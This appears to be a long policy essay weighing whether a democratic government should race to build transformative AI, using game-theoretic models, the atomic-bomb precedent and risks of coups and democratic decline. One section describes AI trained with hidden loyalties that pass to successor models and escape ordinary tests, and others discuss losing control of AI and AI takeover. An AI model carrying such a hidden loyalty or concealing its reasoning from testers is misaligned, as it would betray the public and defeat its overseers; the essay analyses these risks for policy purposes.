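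They then derive three dangers, the most immediate of which is war. If China understood that an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeded, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. If China didn't understand the stakes, it would have no such reason, but it also wouldn't be racing, so the United States would have no reason to race. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but large data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the United States to spare time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to attack.

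Another danger is that the makers of an AI that could defeat every army might lose control of it. It would then be as dangerous to them as to anyone else. The sudden improvement that would make it so powerful would also leave them little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is to democracy. Whoever controlled such an AI would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

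Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each wants to hold back if the other does. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The table shows one country's payoffs in their example, and its rival's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
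| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

A country does better by holding back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 10 rather than 2) and by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). It is therefore stable for both to hold back or for both to race, and they need enough trust to reach the better outcome. With these payoffs, they need very little. If the rival holds back with probability *t*, holding back is worth 10*t* and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so a country should hold back whenever *t* is above 11%.

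### When winning alone looks better

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Someone who favours racing could reply that the United States would much rather win alone than hold back together with China. The table below changes only that payoff.

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| 10 or more | No amount is enough |

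Once racing alone is worth more than 10, the value of mutual restraint, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The value of racing alone depends on how good a clean win would be and how likely the state is to get past all three dangers. Suppose a clean win is worth 20 and any other result of racing alone is worth nothing. With an 80% chance of getting past each danger, racing alone is worth about 10.2, so the state should race. With a 70% chance, it is worth about 6.9, and mutual restraint is better.

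The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that states care most about survival. A state that only wants to be safe gains little by dominating a rival that has already agreed to hold back, but a state that wants to dominate gains a lot. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

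Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples suggests that restraint may require far more than 11% trust. In this example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about survival would then race, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident in China's restraint. The example leaves out war and coups, which would make racing less attractive, but it shows that trust dilemmas can be nearly as hard to escape as prisoner's dilemmas.

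Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general condition. Two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, while a cautious country with an accelerating rival has only a chance *x* of being first. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

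(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Mutual caution is stable if *c* is larger than the left-hand side. With *x* at 0.2, *A* at 10 and *B* at 2, the left-hand side is 2.4. If a rival's victory seems less terrible, so that *B* is 6, the left-hand side falls to 1.2, and a smaller shared risk is enough to make caution stable.

Abraham and her colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. If cautious development is more profitable until then, it can be stable while AGI is far away, even when the prize exceeds the risk. But the profits matter less as AGI gets closer, so restraint that has lasted for years could break down when it is most needed.

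Their model treats the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which one can be ahead, and finds that racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level. If one is well ahead and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the country behind keeps racing for a small chance of overtaking it. A democratic government that leads and acts responsibly therefore can't assume that its rival will also act responsibly.

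### Racing as a self-fulfilling choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They lower the payoff for both racing to 1 because a race makes several catastrophes more likely, and solving alignment would prevent only one of them. People could still misuse aligned AI, start a preventive war, or gradually hand over control to machines. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate others. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models before it got there.

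After these two changes, racing and restraint are worth exactly the same if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. A country that took its rival's choice as given would therefore lose nothing by racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly reply that the rival's choice isn't fixed, because a country that races may persuade its rival that restraint is hopeless. They intend their numbers only as a ranking, but taking them literally shows how much this influence matters. If American racing would raise the chance of Chinese racing from 30% to 90%, holding back is worth 2.1 and racing only 1.2. If it would raise the chance from 60% to 70%, holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.6. The best objection to their argument is therefore that China will do much the same whatever the United States does. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain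 to race, because they don't think any rival is certain to.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, objected more bluntly to Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, or "entente", in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark thinks people are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that hurried to build it would lose control of it just as its adversaries would. He calls the result a suicide race. He would rather countries develop AI tools for particular purposes and keep AGI off limits until its makers can show it is safe.

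Supporters of the entente can reply that this assumes learning to control the AI will take longer than the coalition's lead lasts. If it takes less time, the coalition could win safely. Tegmark's alternative also requires China to hold back, which he expects it to do because its government doesn't want to lose control either. He may be right, but only if Chinese leaders take the danger as seriously as he does. Katzke and Futerman's objection to the entente applies even if the AI is perfectly controllable. They think Amodei's language of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" (the year the Soviet Union collapsed) gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

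### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't win the race might try to stop anyone else from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state trying to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, so it wouldn't try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the threats could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

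If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, an openly declared project to win the race would probably fail. Moving the best researchers and chips into one secure government facility might make sabotage easier because, as Katzke and Futerman note, a centralised project is more vulnerable to a single attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence would be stable. As AI companies improve their defences, covert sabotage may stop working, leaving only the threat of missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres. A government might launch such a strike because it wrongly believed that a building held a dangerous project. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with fewer chips, so in time there may be no large data centre to threaten. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying instead on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

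Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang respond to the charge of warmongering by saying that they aren't calling for attacks. They think states can already sabotage one another's projects and have reasons to do so, and that it is better to stabilize this situation than to ignore it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this. They note that a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say whether a race or sabotage is more dangerous. They add that even a temporary delay might be valuable if it gave people time to work on alignment.

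### Why war could become rational

A rational government might start a war over another country's computers, even though war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. The usual explanation is a *commitment problem*, in which the side that expects to become dominant can't make a believable promise about what it will do afterwards.

Suppose two countries each have half of something worth 100. One is about to become dominant and will then leave the other with 5. If the other attacks now, it can expect to end up with 30 after the damage from the war. The rising country would gladly promise it 40 forever, and both would prefer that to war. But once the rising country is dominant, it will have no reason to keep the promise. The other country knows this, so it attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood anything.

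Patell and Guest identify two reasons why this problem would be especially bad with powerful AI. First, the gains from dominance could be so large that they far outweigh any ordinary penalty for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation. Second, a country's intentions can change with its leaders. This is particularly awkward for a democracy, because a president can't promise how the next one will behave, and a rival may expect whoever holds so much power to become more aggressive.

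Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. It may doubt that AI can make anyone dominant, that the United States will get such an AI first, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. In the example, if the weaker country will keep its 50 unless all three fears come true, it should attack only if the chance of all three is above about 44%. If it gives each fear an 80% chance, given the others, the combined chance is 51% and it attacks. If reassurance lowers the chance it gives the third fear to 60%, the combined chance falls to 38% and it doesn't attack. Reassurance could therefore prevent a war without being fully convincing. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

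A nuclear war would also be far worse than the example assumes. If the weaker country expected war to leave it with only 10, it would need to be about 89% sure its fears were right before attacking. This fits with a RAND study. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* concludes that the absolute probability of war is low. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over research that seems harmless. But they think this could change if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

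The RAND study also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. If so, the democratic government that built AGI first might be the most likely attacker, because it would see China about to catch up and have a brief chance to stop it. The newsletter Import AI (2025) inferred from the study that telling leaders how powerful AI may become, though the obvious way to make them careful, may also make them more willing to fight over it.

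### The atomic bomb as a test case

In the Manhattan Project, the United States tried to build a technology it hoped would be decisive before Germany did, but the race turned out to be largely one-sided. The project grew out of fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb, which Albert Einstein raised with President Roosevelt in a 1939 letter written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, and by late 1944 American investigators had found strong evidence that it was nowhere near having one. The project continued anyway, and in August 1945 the United States used two bombs on Japan.

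The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years. The United States didn't use it to conquer or disarm the Soviet Union, although some people proposed a preventive war. In 1946 it offered to hand atomic weapons to an international authority, but only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first and rejected the plan. The monopoly also gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin the following year.

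Soviet leaders responded much as the theory predicts. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed that the work had become a secret weapons project, and wrote to Stalin. A small Soviet programme began soon afterwards and became a top priority after Hiroshima. With the help of spies such as Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb in August 1949. Within months President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Even Britain, an American ally, decided to build its own bomb after Congress cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946.

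The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, and it supports both sides. A democracy behaved with some restraint while it alone had the bomb, but its restraint did not reassure its main rival. The Soviet Union might have built a bomb even if the United States had never started, though probably later. Bombs were also scarce and couldn't help design better bombs, so a government whose AI was rapidly improving itself might gain far more from a four-year monopoly and be more tempted to use it.

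Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks writers have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who is in command, what safety means, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself. An American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, whereas the heads of a few companies make the critical decisions about AI. Companies also release AI models for the public to use and improve, unlike nuclear weapons, and much of the harm may come later, when other people misuse those models. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. But a government that copied the Manhattan Project would further concentrate authority over AI without dealing with the models already in public use.

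### Is China racing for superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China is not already racing as fast as it can, which would mean an American project could still provoke it to speed up. China's public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest that it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added that researchers still moved between countries, many of the best models were open, and governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

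These sources are less independent than they look. Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers that argue against racing, and both rely on work by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supports the idea that it is racing for AGI. A secret programme might leave little such evidence.

There is also some evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. One company's plan isn't government policy, but private companies lead the American effort too, so it would be inconsistent to count OpenAI's ambitions as evidence that America is racing and ignore Alibaba's. The American government hasn't raced consistently either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly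 loosened its controls on chip exports to China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, traces how companies used that story. In 2017 China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Military suppliers used the same argument to ask for more spending, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had won military contracts, ran a full-page newspaper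 advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". That March he co-wrote the paper on deterrence by sabotage. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government support.

Commercial motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. People without an obvious financial interest also promoted the idea of a race. According to Transformer, researchers worried about catastrophic risks helped to shape the Biden administration's chip controls. Some of these researchers worked at organisations funded by Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder. Some expected AGI to arrive soon and to give whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

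On balance, the public evidence suggests Chinese companies are competing hard but doesn't show that the Chinese government has made superintelligence its overriding goal. An American project could therefore still change what China does. If China merged its leading laboratories, stopped releasing open models and kept its researchers from leaving, that would be much stronger evidence of a race. But China might also do these things because it believed the United States had started one.

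## Whether a democratic government would be a safe holder of this power

If a democratic government builds transformative AI first, without a war, and keeps it under control, everyone then depends on whoever directs that AI. People trust democracies with power because voters, courts and legislatures limit what leaders can do. But those limits developed when leaders needed millions of people to cooperate with them, and AI could make that cooperation less necessary.

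### A government or a company

Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. If AI improves itself fast enough, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then give power away only if it chose to, for example by publishing its models.

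If that happens, Forethought would rather the project belonged to a government than to a company. Boards and shareholder votes exist to run businesses, and nobody has tested them as ways to govern political power. An AI that obeyed the chief executive would make that person close to an autocrat. An AI that answered to the board would be somewhat safer, but the chief executive might outwit, win over or ignore the directors. Even a board that kept control would answer mainly to the largest shareholders, a small fraction of society. Democracy is the best approach to political power that people have tried. Forethought also expects a government to take over any private project that was about to become so powerful, so without a planned government project there may be a hasty one.

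One argument against a government holding this power is that a company is less likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and has the force to stop it. Nobody in the country has the same power over the government itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10% chance of gaining overwhelming power and would abuse it 60% of the time, while a government has a 40% chance of gaining it and would abuse it 25% of the time. The chance of abuse is then 6% with the company and 10% with the government, even though the government is less likely to abuse the power if it gains it. Forethought argues only that the world-government scenario makes a government-led project more desirable than it would otherwise be, and leaves open whether such a project is best overall.

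Adam Thierer argues against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the big AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer opposes both government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes or profit sharing. Under either, he says, officials would have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks these political decisions would replace the market process in which many firms discover what works by trying different things. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and generally applicable regulations.

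He also worries about freedom of speech, the main subject of the R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*. The article quotes the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff, who told a House hearing that a few Americans could end up deciding, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas everyone else may discuss. The danger grows as people rely more on AI for news and advice, because a government that directed the AI could influence what voters learn about the government.

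Thierer's economic argument assumes that competitors survive, because the market could not restrain a company that had turned a short lead into overwhelming power. Forethought's reason for preferring public control mostly disappears if several companies stay close together, since none of them would then be about to become a world government. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how suddenly AI will improve, but the argument about speech applies whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

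### One project or several

A government can be heavily involved in AI without merging the companies that build it, for example by hiring several of them as defence contractors. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging them would help.

A merger would end the race between American companies, although teams inside the new project might still compete. Regulation could partly achieve this too. Some competition also helps safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips would speed up American development, but bureaucracy would slow it down, and China might respond with a merger of its own. Politicians who created the project to beat China would also find it awkward to pause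 at the crucial moment, however large their lead.

Security could also get better or worse. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. If it grew large enough, it might also have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies combined.

It is much clearer that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have only weaker AI. It would probably also be closer to the president, who has limited time and can supervise one project more closely than five.

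Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably be bad because of this concentration of power. It is more confident that nobody should be sure either way. Its conclusion could change if it turned out that separate companies can't protect their models well enough, that regulation can't restrain the race between them, that China couldn't keep up with a merged project, or that somebody has designed a single project with reliable protection against coups.

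Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely AI takeover is. Forethought's note puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of AI takeover by a tenth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that these outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 10%, the merger does more harm than good, because it removes 1 point of risk and adds 3. If the risk is 50%, the merger is worthwhile, because it removes 5 points and adds 3.

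Forethought disputes the view that rising training costs make a merger of AI projects inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Forethought also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well they are designed. One accountable project that has to share its technology could be safer than several badly regulated ones, and several well-regulated companies could be safer than a monopoly run by the president's friends.

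### How a small group could seize power

After a democracy builds transformative AI, someone inside it might use the AI to end the democracy. The head of government, a general or the head of an AI company could try.

Today a coup needs many helpers, and any of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 people and each has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is only 12%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs just two people, that chance rises to 81%.

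People who study AI-enabled coups describe three main routes. The most visible is to replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders. A head of government could do much of this legally and for respectable reasons, since machines may be cheaper and faster, and sending them into battle spares soldiers' lives. The danger depends on whether the systems put the law or their commander first, and a few people could decide this in a technical document that hardly anyone reads.

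A second route is for developers to give AI a hidden loyalty, training it to serve everyone in normal circumstances but to help one person seize power when the chance came. Because AI now does a growing share of building new AI, it might pass this loyalty on to its successors, and the army might then buy them without knowing about it. Ordinary tests could easily miss the loyalty, especially now that models can better control what their reasoning shows.

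The remaining route is exclusive access to the most capable AI. AI companies already have internal models far stronger than the ones they sell. If AI research sped up sharply, a handful of people might have the equivalent of millions of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers for some months, while the courts, the legislature and the press had only the previous generation of AI.

A government-led project makes some of this easier, because it puts the army and the most advanced AI under the same chief executive. The head of a private company would still have to get AI into the army or defeat the army. But the company's staff might have more freedom to tamper with a model before any outsider inspected it.

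Nobody has yet carried out a coup using AI in place of people, and the AI would have to be reliable enough to replace them in dangerous and unfamiliar situations. An attempt could instead end in an AI takeover, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power and couldn't ask ordinary staff to check on it.

The risk of a coup lowers the value of a democratic government's victory. Suppose, as before, that a race is worth 0.07. If a lasting democracy is worth 0.15 and a future under whoever seized the AI is worth 0.03, that victory is still better than a race unless the chance of a seizure is above 67%. If a lasting democracy is worth only 0.09, that threshold falls to 33%.

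### How voters could lose influence without a coup

Democracy could also fade without anyone plotting against it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. This everyday dependence may do more to keep a government in line than elections, which are the most visible check. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that needed educated workers to compete. They invested in schools and the rule of law, which helped them become democracies about two generations later.

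*Rentier states*, which live off income such as oil revenue, depend less on their people. They can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing ordinary people, who then take less part in politics. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. If it now gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, a policy that made people 10% poorer would cost it about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 90% of all taxes, the same policy would cost it 1%.

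Soldiers and police officers also restrain governments. They come from the population they control, so a government that treats people too badly risks mutiny, and some officers will refuse particular orders. An automated force removes this restraint, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, they could become so complicated that people can't understand or challenge them without AI.

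Kulveit and colleagues point out that handing the work of government to AI could look like progress. Crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. People would still vote, but the politicians they elected would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. Governments would find this shift hard to resist because a country that kept people in charge of its army and economy could fall behind one that did not. This favours a long lead, since a government without a close rival could keep people in important roles with less risk of falling behind.

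Norway, a major oil producer, makes the comparison with oil states less discouraging. It was a democracy long before it found oil, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places it among the three countries with the highest scores for liberal democracy. Strong institutions may therefore survive a government's new source of income. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to work and to serve in its army, whereas a heavily automated state might not need its citizens for either.

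Kulveit and colleagues may also underestimate how people would react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters who were losing their jobs would still have their votes for a while and could use them to tax or restrict AI. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make this harder. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because each system could do what its owner wanted while citizens as a whole lost influence.

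### What would make the loss permanent

Democracies have often collapsed and later recovered, because dictators die, their successors quarrel, and officials stop obeying. According to Nord and colleagues, 70% of autocracies that start to democratise succeed. If AI prevented such recoveries, even a very stable democracy would be in danger, because any collapse would be permanent.

Suppose a democracy has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 4% chance each year of becoming a democracy again. Over the long run, the country is democratic 80% of the time. Now suppose AI halves the yearly risk to democracy, to 0.5%, but also makes every dictatorship permanent. A country that starts as a democracy then has a 37% chance of still being one after 200 years, and less than a 1% chance after 1,000. In the long run, therefore, whether a country can recover from dictatorship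 matters more than how rarely it becomes one.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how a regime could become permanent. Written constitutions are vague, and later generations reinterpret them. A regime with AGI could instead store a detailed record of its founders' values, perhaps with an AI that could predict how they would have judged a new case. Computers could preserve this record indefinitely by keeping many copies and correcting errors. AI systems could then enforce these values without growing old, losing interest or competing to succeed one another. If the regime had no serious rivals, little could overthrow it. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that such institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

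MacAskill adds other mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers might be able to live indefinitely, or to design the beings who come after them to have suitable values. If people settle other star systems and these prove easy to defend, the first division of space could also last. An elected government, not only a dictator, could use any of these mechanisms.

The technology could also protect democracy by enforcing a rule that elections must continue. This would remove the small yearly risk in the example, but only if the people who wrote the rule had thought of every important way around it. Otherwise a government might keep holding elections that no longer decided anything. The people in charge would also have to want a permanent rule, and some would want to remain free to change their minds.

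### How democratic the leading democracies are

The United States is the strongest candidate to build transformative AI first, and its democracy has been weakening. *Democracy Report 2026* is the annual report of V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that rates countries using the judgments of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its main index combines free elections, civil liberties, and checks on the executive by courts and legislatures. Nord and colleagues found that American democracy has fallen back to its 1965 level on this index, and that the country is no longer a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Elections remained stable, but the score for the legislature's ability to constrain the executive had the worst decline, falling by a third in 2025 to its lowest point in over a century.

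Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes that V-Dem still counts the United States as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections. Democracy Without Borders reports V-Dem's warning that a country close to the line between two categories is harder to classify. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than the new label. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which uses a different method, had already moved the United States from "full" to "flawed" democracy in its index for 2016.

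Congress's power over the president has declined more than any other part of American democracy. This matters for transformative AI because Congress and the courts would have to supervise the project between presidential elections, which happen only every four years, and AI can change a great deal in a few months.

Other democracies are not obviously safer. Nord and colleagues list the United Kingdom and seven members of the European Union, including Italy, among the countries becoming less democratic, though all of them are still far more democratic than China, which is near the bottom of the index. Forethought also cites a survey in which 31% of people in the countries most likely to join a shared AGI project said that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern.

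In 2025, 44 of 179 countries were becoming less democratic, compared with 12 in 2005. Most such declines do not end in autocracy within a year. According to Democracy Without Borders, three countries moved from democracy to autocracy in V-Dem's latest assessment (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Zambia), and three moved the other way. The world has 87 democracies, so about 3% failed in a year. Rich, long-established democracies have failed much less often. But even a risk of 0.5% a year adds up to about 5% over ten years, not counting any risk that AI might add.

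*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. It used indicators more objective than expert ratings, such as how often governments lose elections, and suggested that the experts may have become more pessimistic. Its data end before 2025, so they don't show whether V-Dem is right about the United States now.

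### What the American government has set up

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire AGI. The government has since announced much looser efforts.

The US government began with voluntary testing, under agreements that let CAISI evaluate companies' models before release (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which companies can give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Officials finished the framework for these evaluations in August but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework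 behind closed doors*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

The government can also coerce companies when it wants to. Fortune says that in June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by imposing export controls on them, then worked with the company to improve security before they became available. This supports Forethought's expectation that a government would step in if a private project became too powerful. It also shows that officials can decide whether a company may sell its best AI even when the government owns no part of the company.

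On 29 September, six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, and that nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

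These promises could reduce accidents, but they do little to prevent the abuse of power. The first layer of controls covers risks such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. None of the four addresses hidden loyalties or who may use a company's strongest internal models. They also apply only to companies, so they don't limit what the government may do with AI. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he hasn't said who would be on it or how it would work.

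The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October, and RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) prints the president's announcement. Clayton leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and they report to the president and his chief of staff. They have 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, their recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

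The force's name reflects a change of vocabulary. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as STL.News explains. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November and kept its existing programmes. The Justice Department has created a task force too, mainly to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Foreign governments may still take the new language seriously, especially when the Pentagon's head of AI says his office will use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to ensure military superiority.

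The United States still has no government-led project, but the president has considerable influence over private ones. Most of that influence comes from executive orders, export controls and personal agreements with company leaders, which Congress did not design and can't easily supervise. A national project built on these arrangements would start with weak checks on the president.

### Safeguards within one country

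Forethought objects that, under most plans for a well-run national project, nothing concrete would stop the project from ignoring its own rules once it had enough power. Safeguards are therefore more useful if they prevent a few people from gaining that power, or if they cannot be removed without others noticing.

A government could split control by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone trains a new model, changes the principles it follows or deploys it in the military. If a plotter has a 10% chance of winning over each of three bodies, and their decisions are independent, the chance of winning over all three is 0.1%. But if there is an 8% chance that one party or leader will gain control of all three at once, the overall risk is at least 8%, and adding a fourth body under the same control would not help. In a country where the legislature already defers to the president,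 some of these bodies would have to get their authority from elsewhere, such as the courts or the opposition party.

Requiring the leading project to sell access to its AI would make it harder for anyone to have exclusive use of the technology. Forethought suggests making the project sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The project could also be required to sell competitors the models it trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one, which would limit its lead. Alternatively, a national project could do only the basic training and safety testing, and leave companies to adapt and sell the models. All these measures would put dangerous abilities into more hands, and foreign developers could copy the models, so the country would lose some of the lead it was supposed to use for safety. The measures are also less reliable under a single project than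 under several competing ones, because competing companies need the money from selling their AI, while a government could stop sharing whenever it liked.

Transparency helps the other safeguards work. Legislators and judges can't restrain a project if they don't know what its AI can do, who gives it instructions and what principles it follows. Outside experts need enough access to check the AI for hidden loyalties, and employees need a safe way to report what they see. Outsiders can check very little if the government won't describe its framework at all. Some secrets are legitimate, since publishing a model's weaknesses could help thieves, and publishing precise figures about the country's lead could make the race more dangerous. A committee that included opposition legislators could review such information in private.

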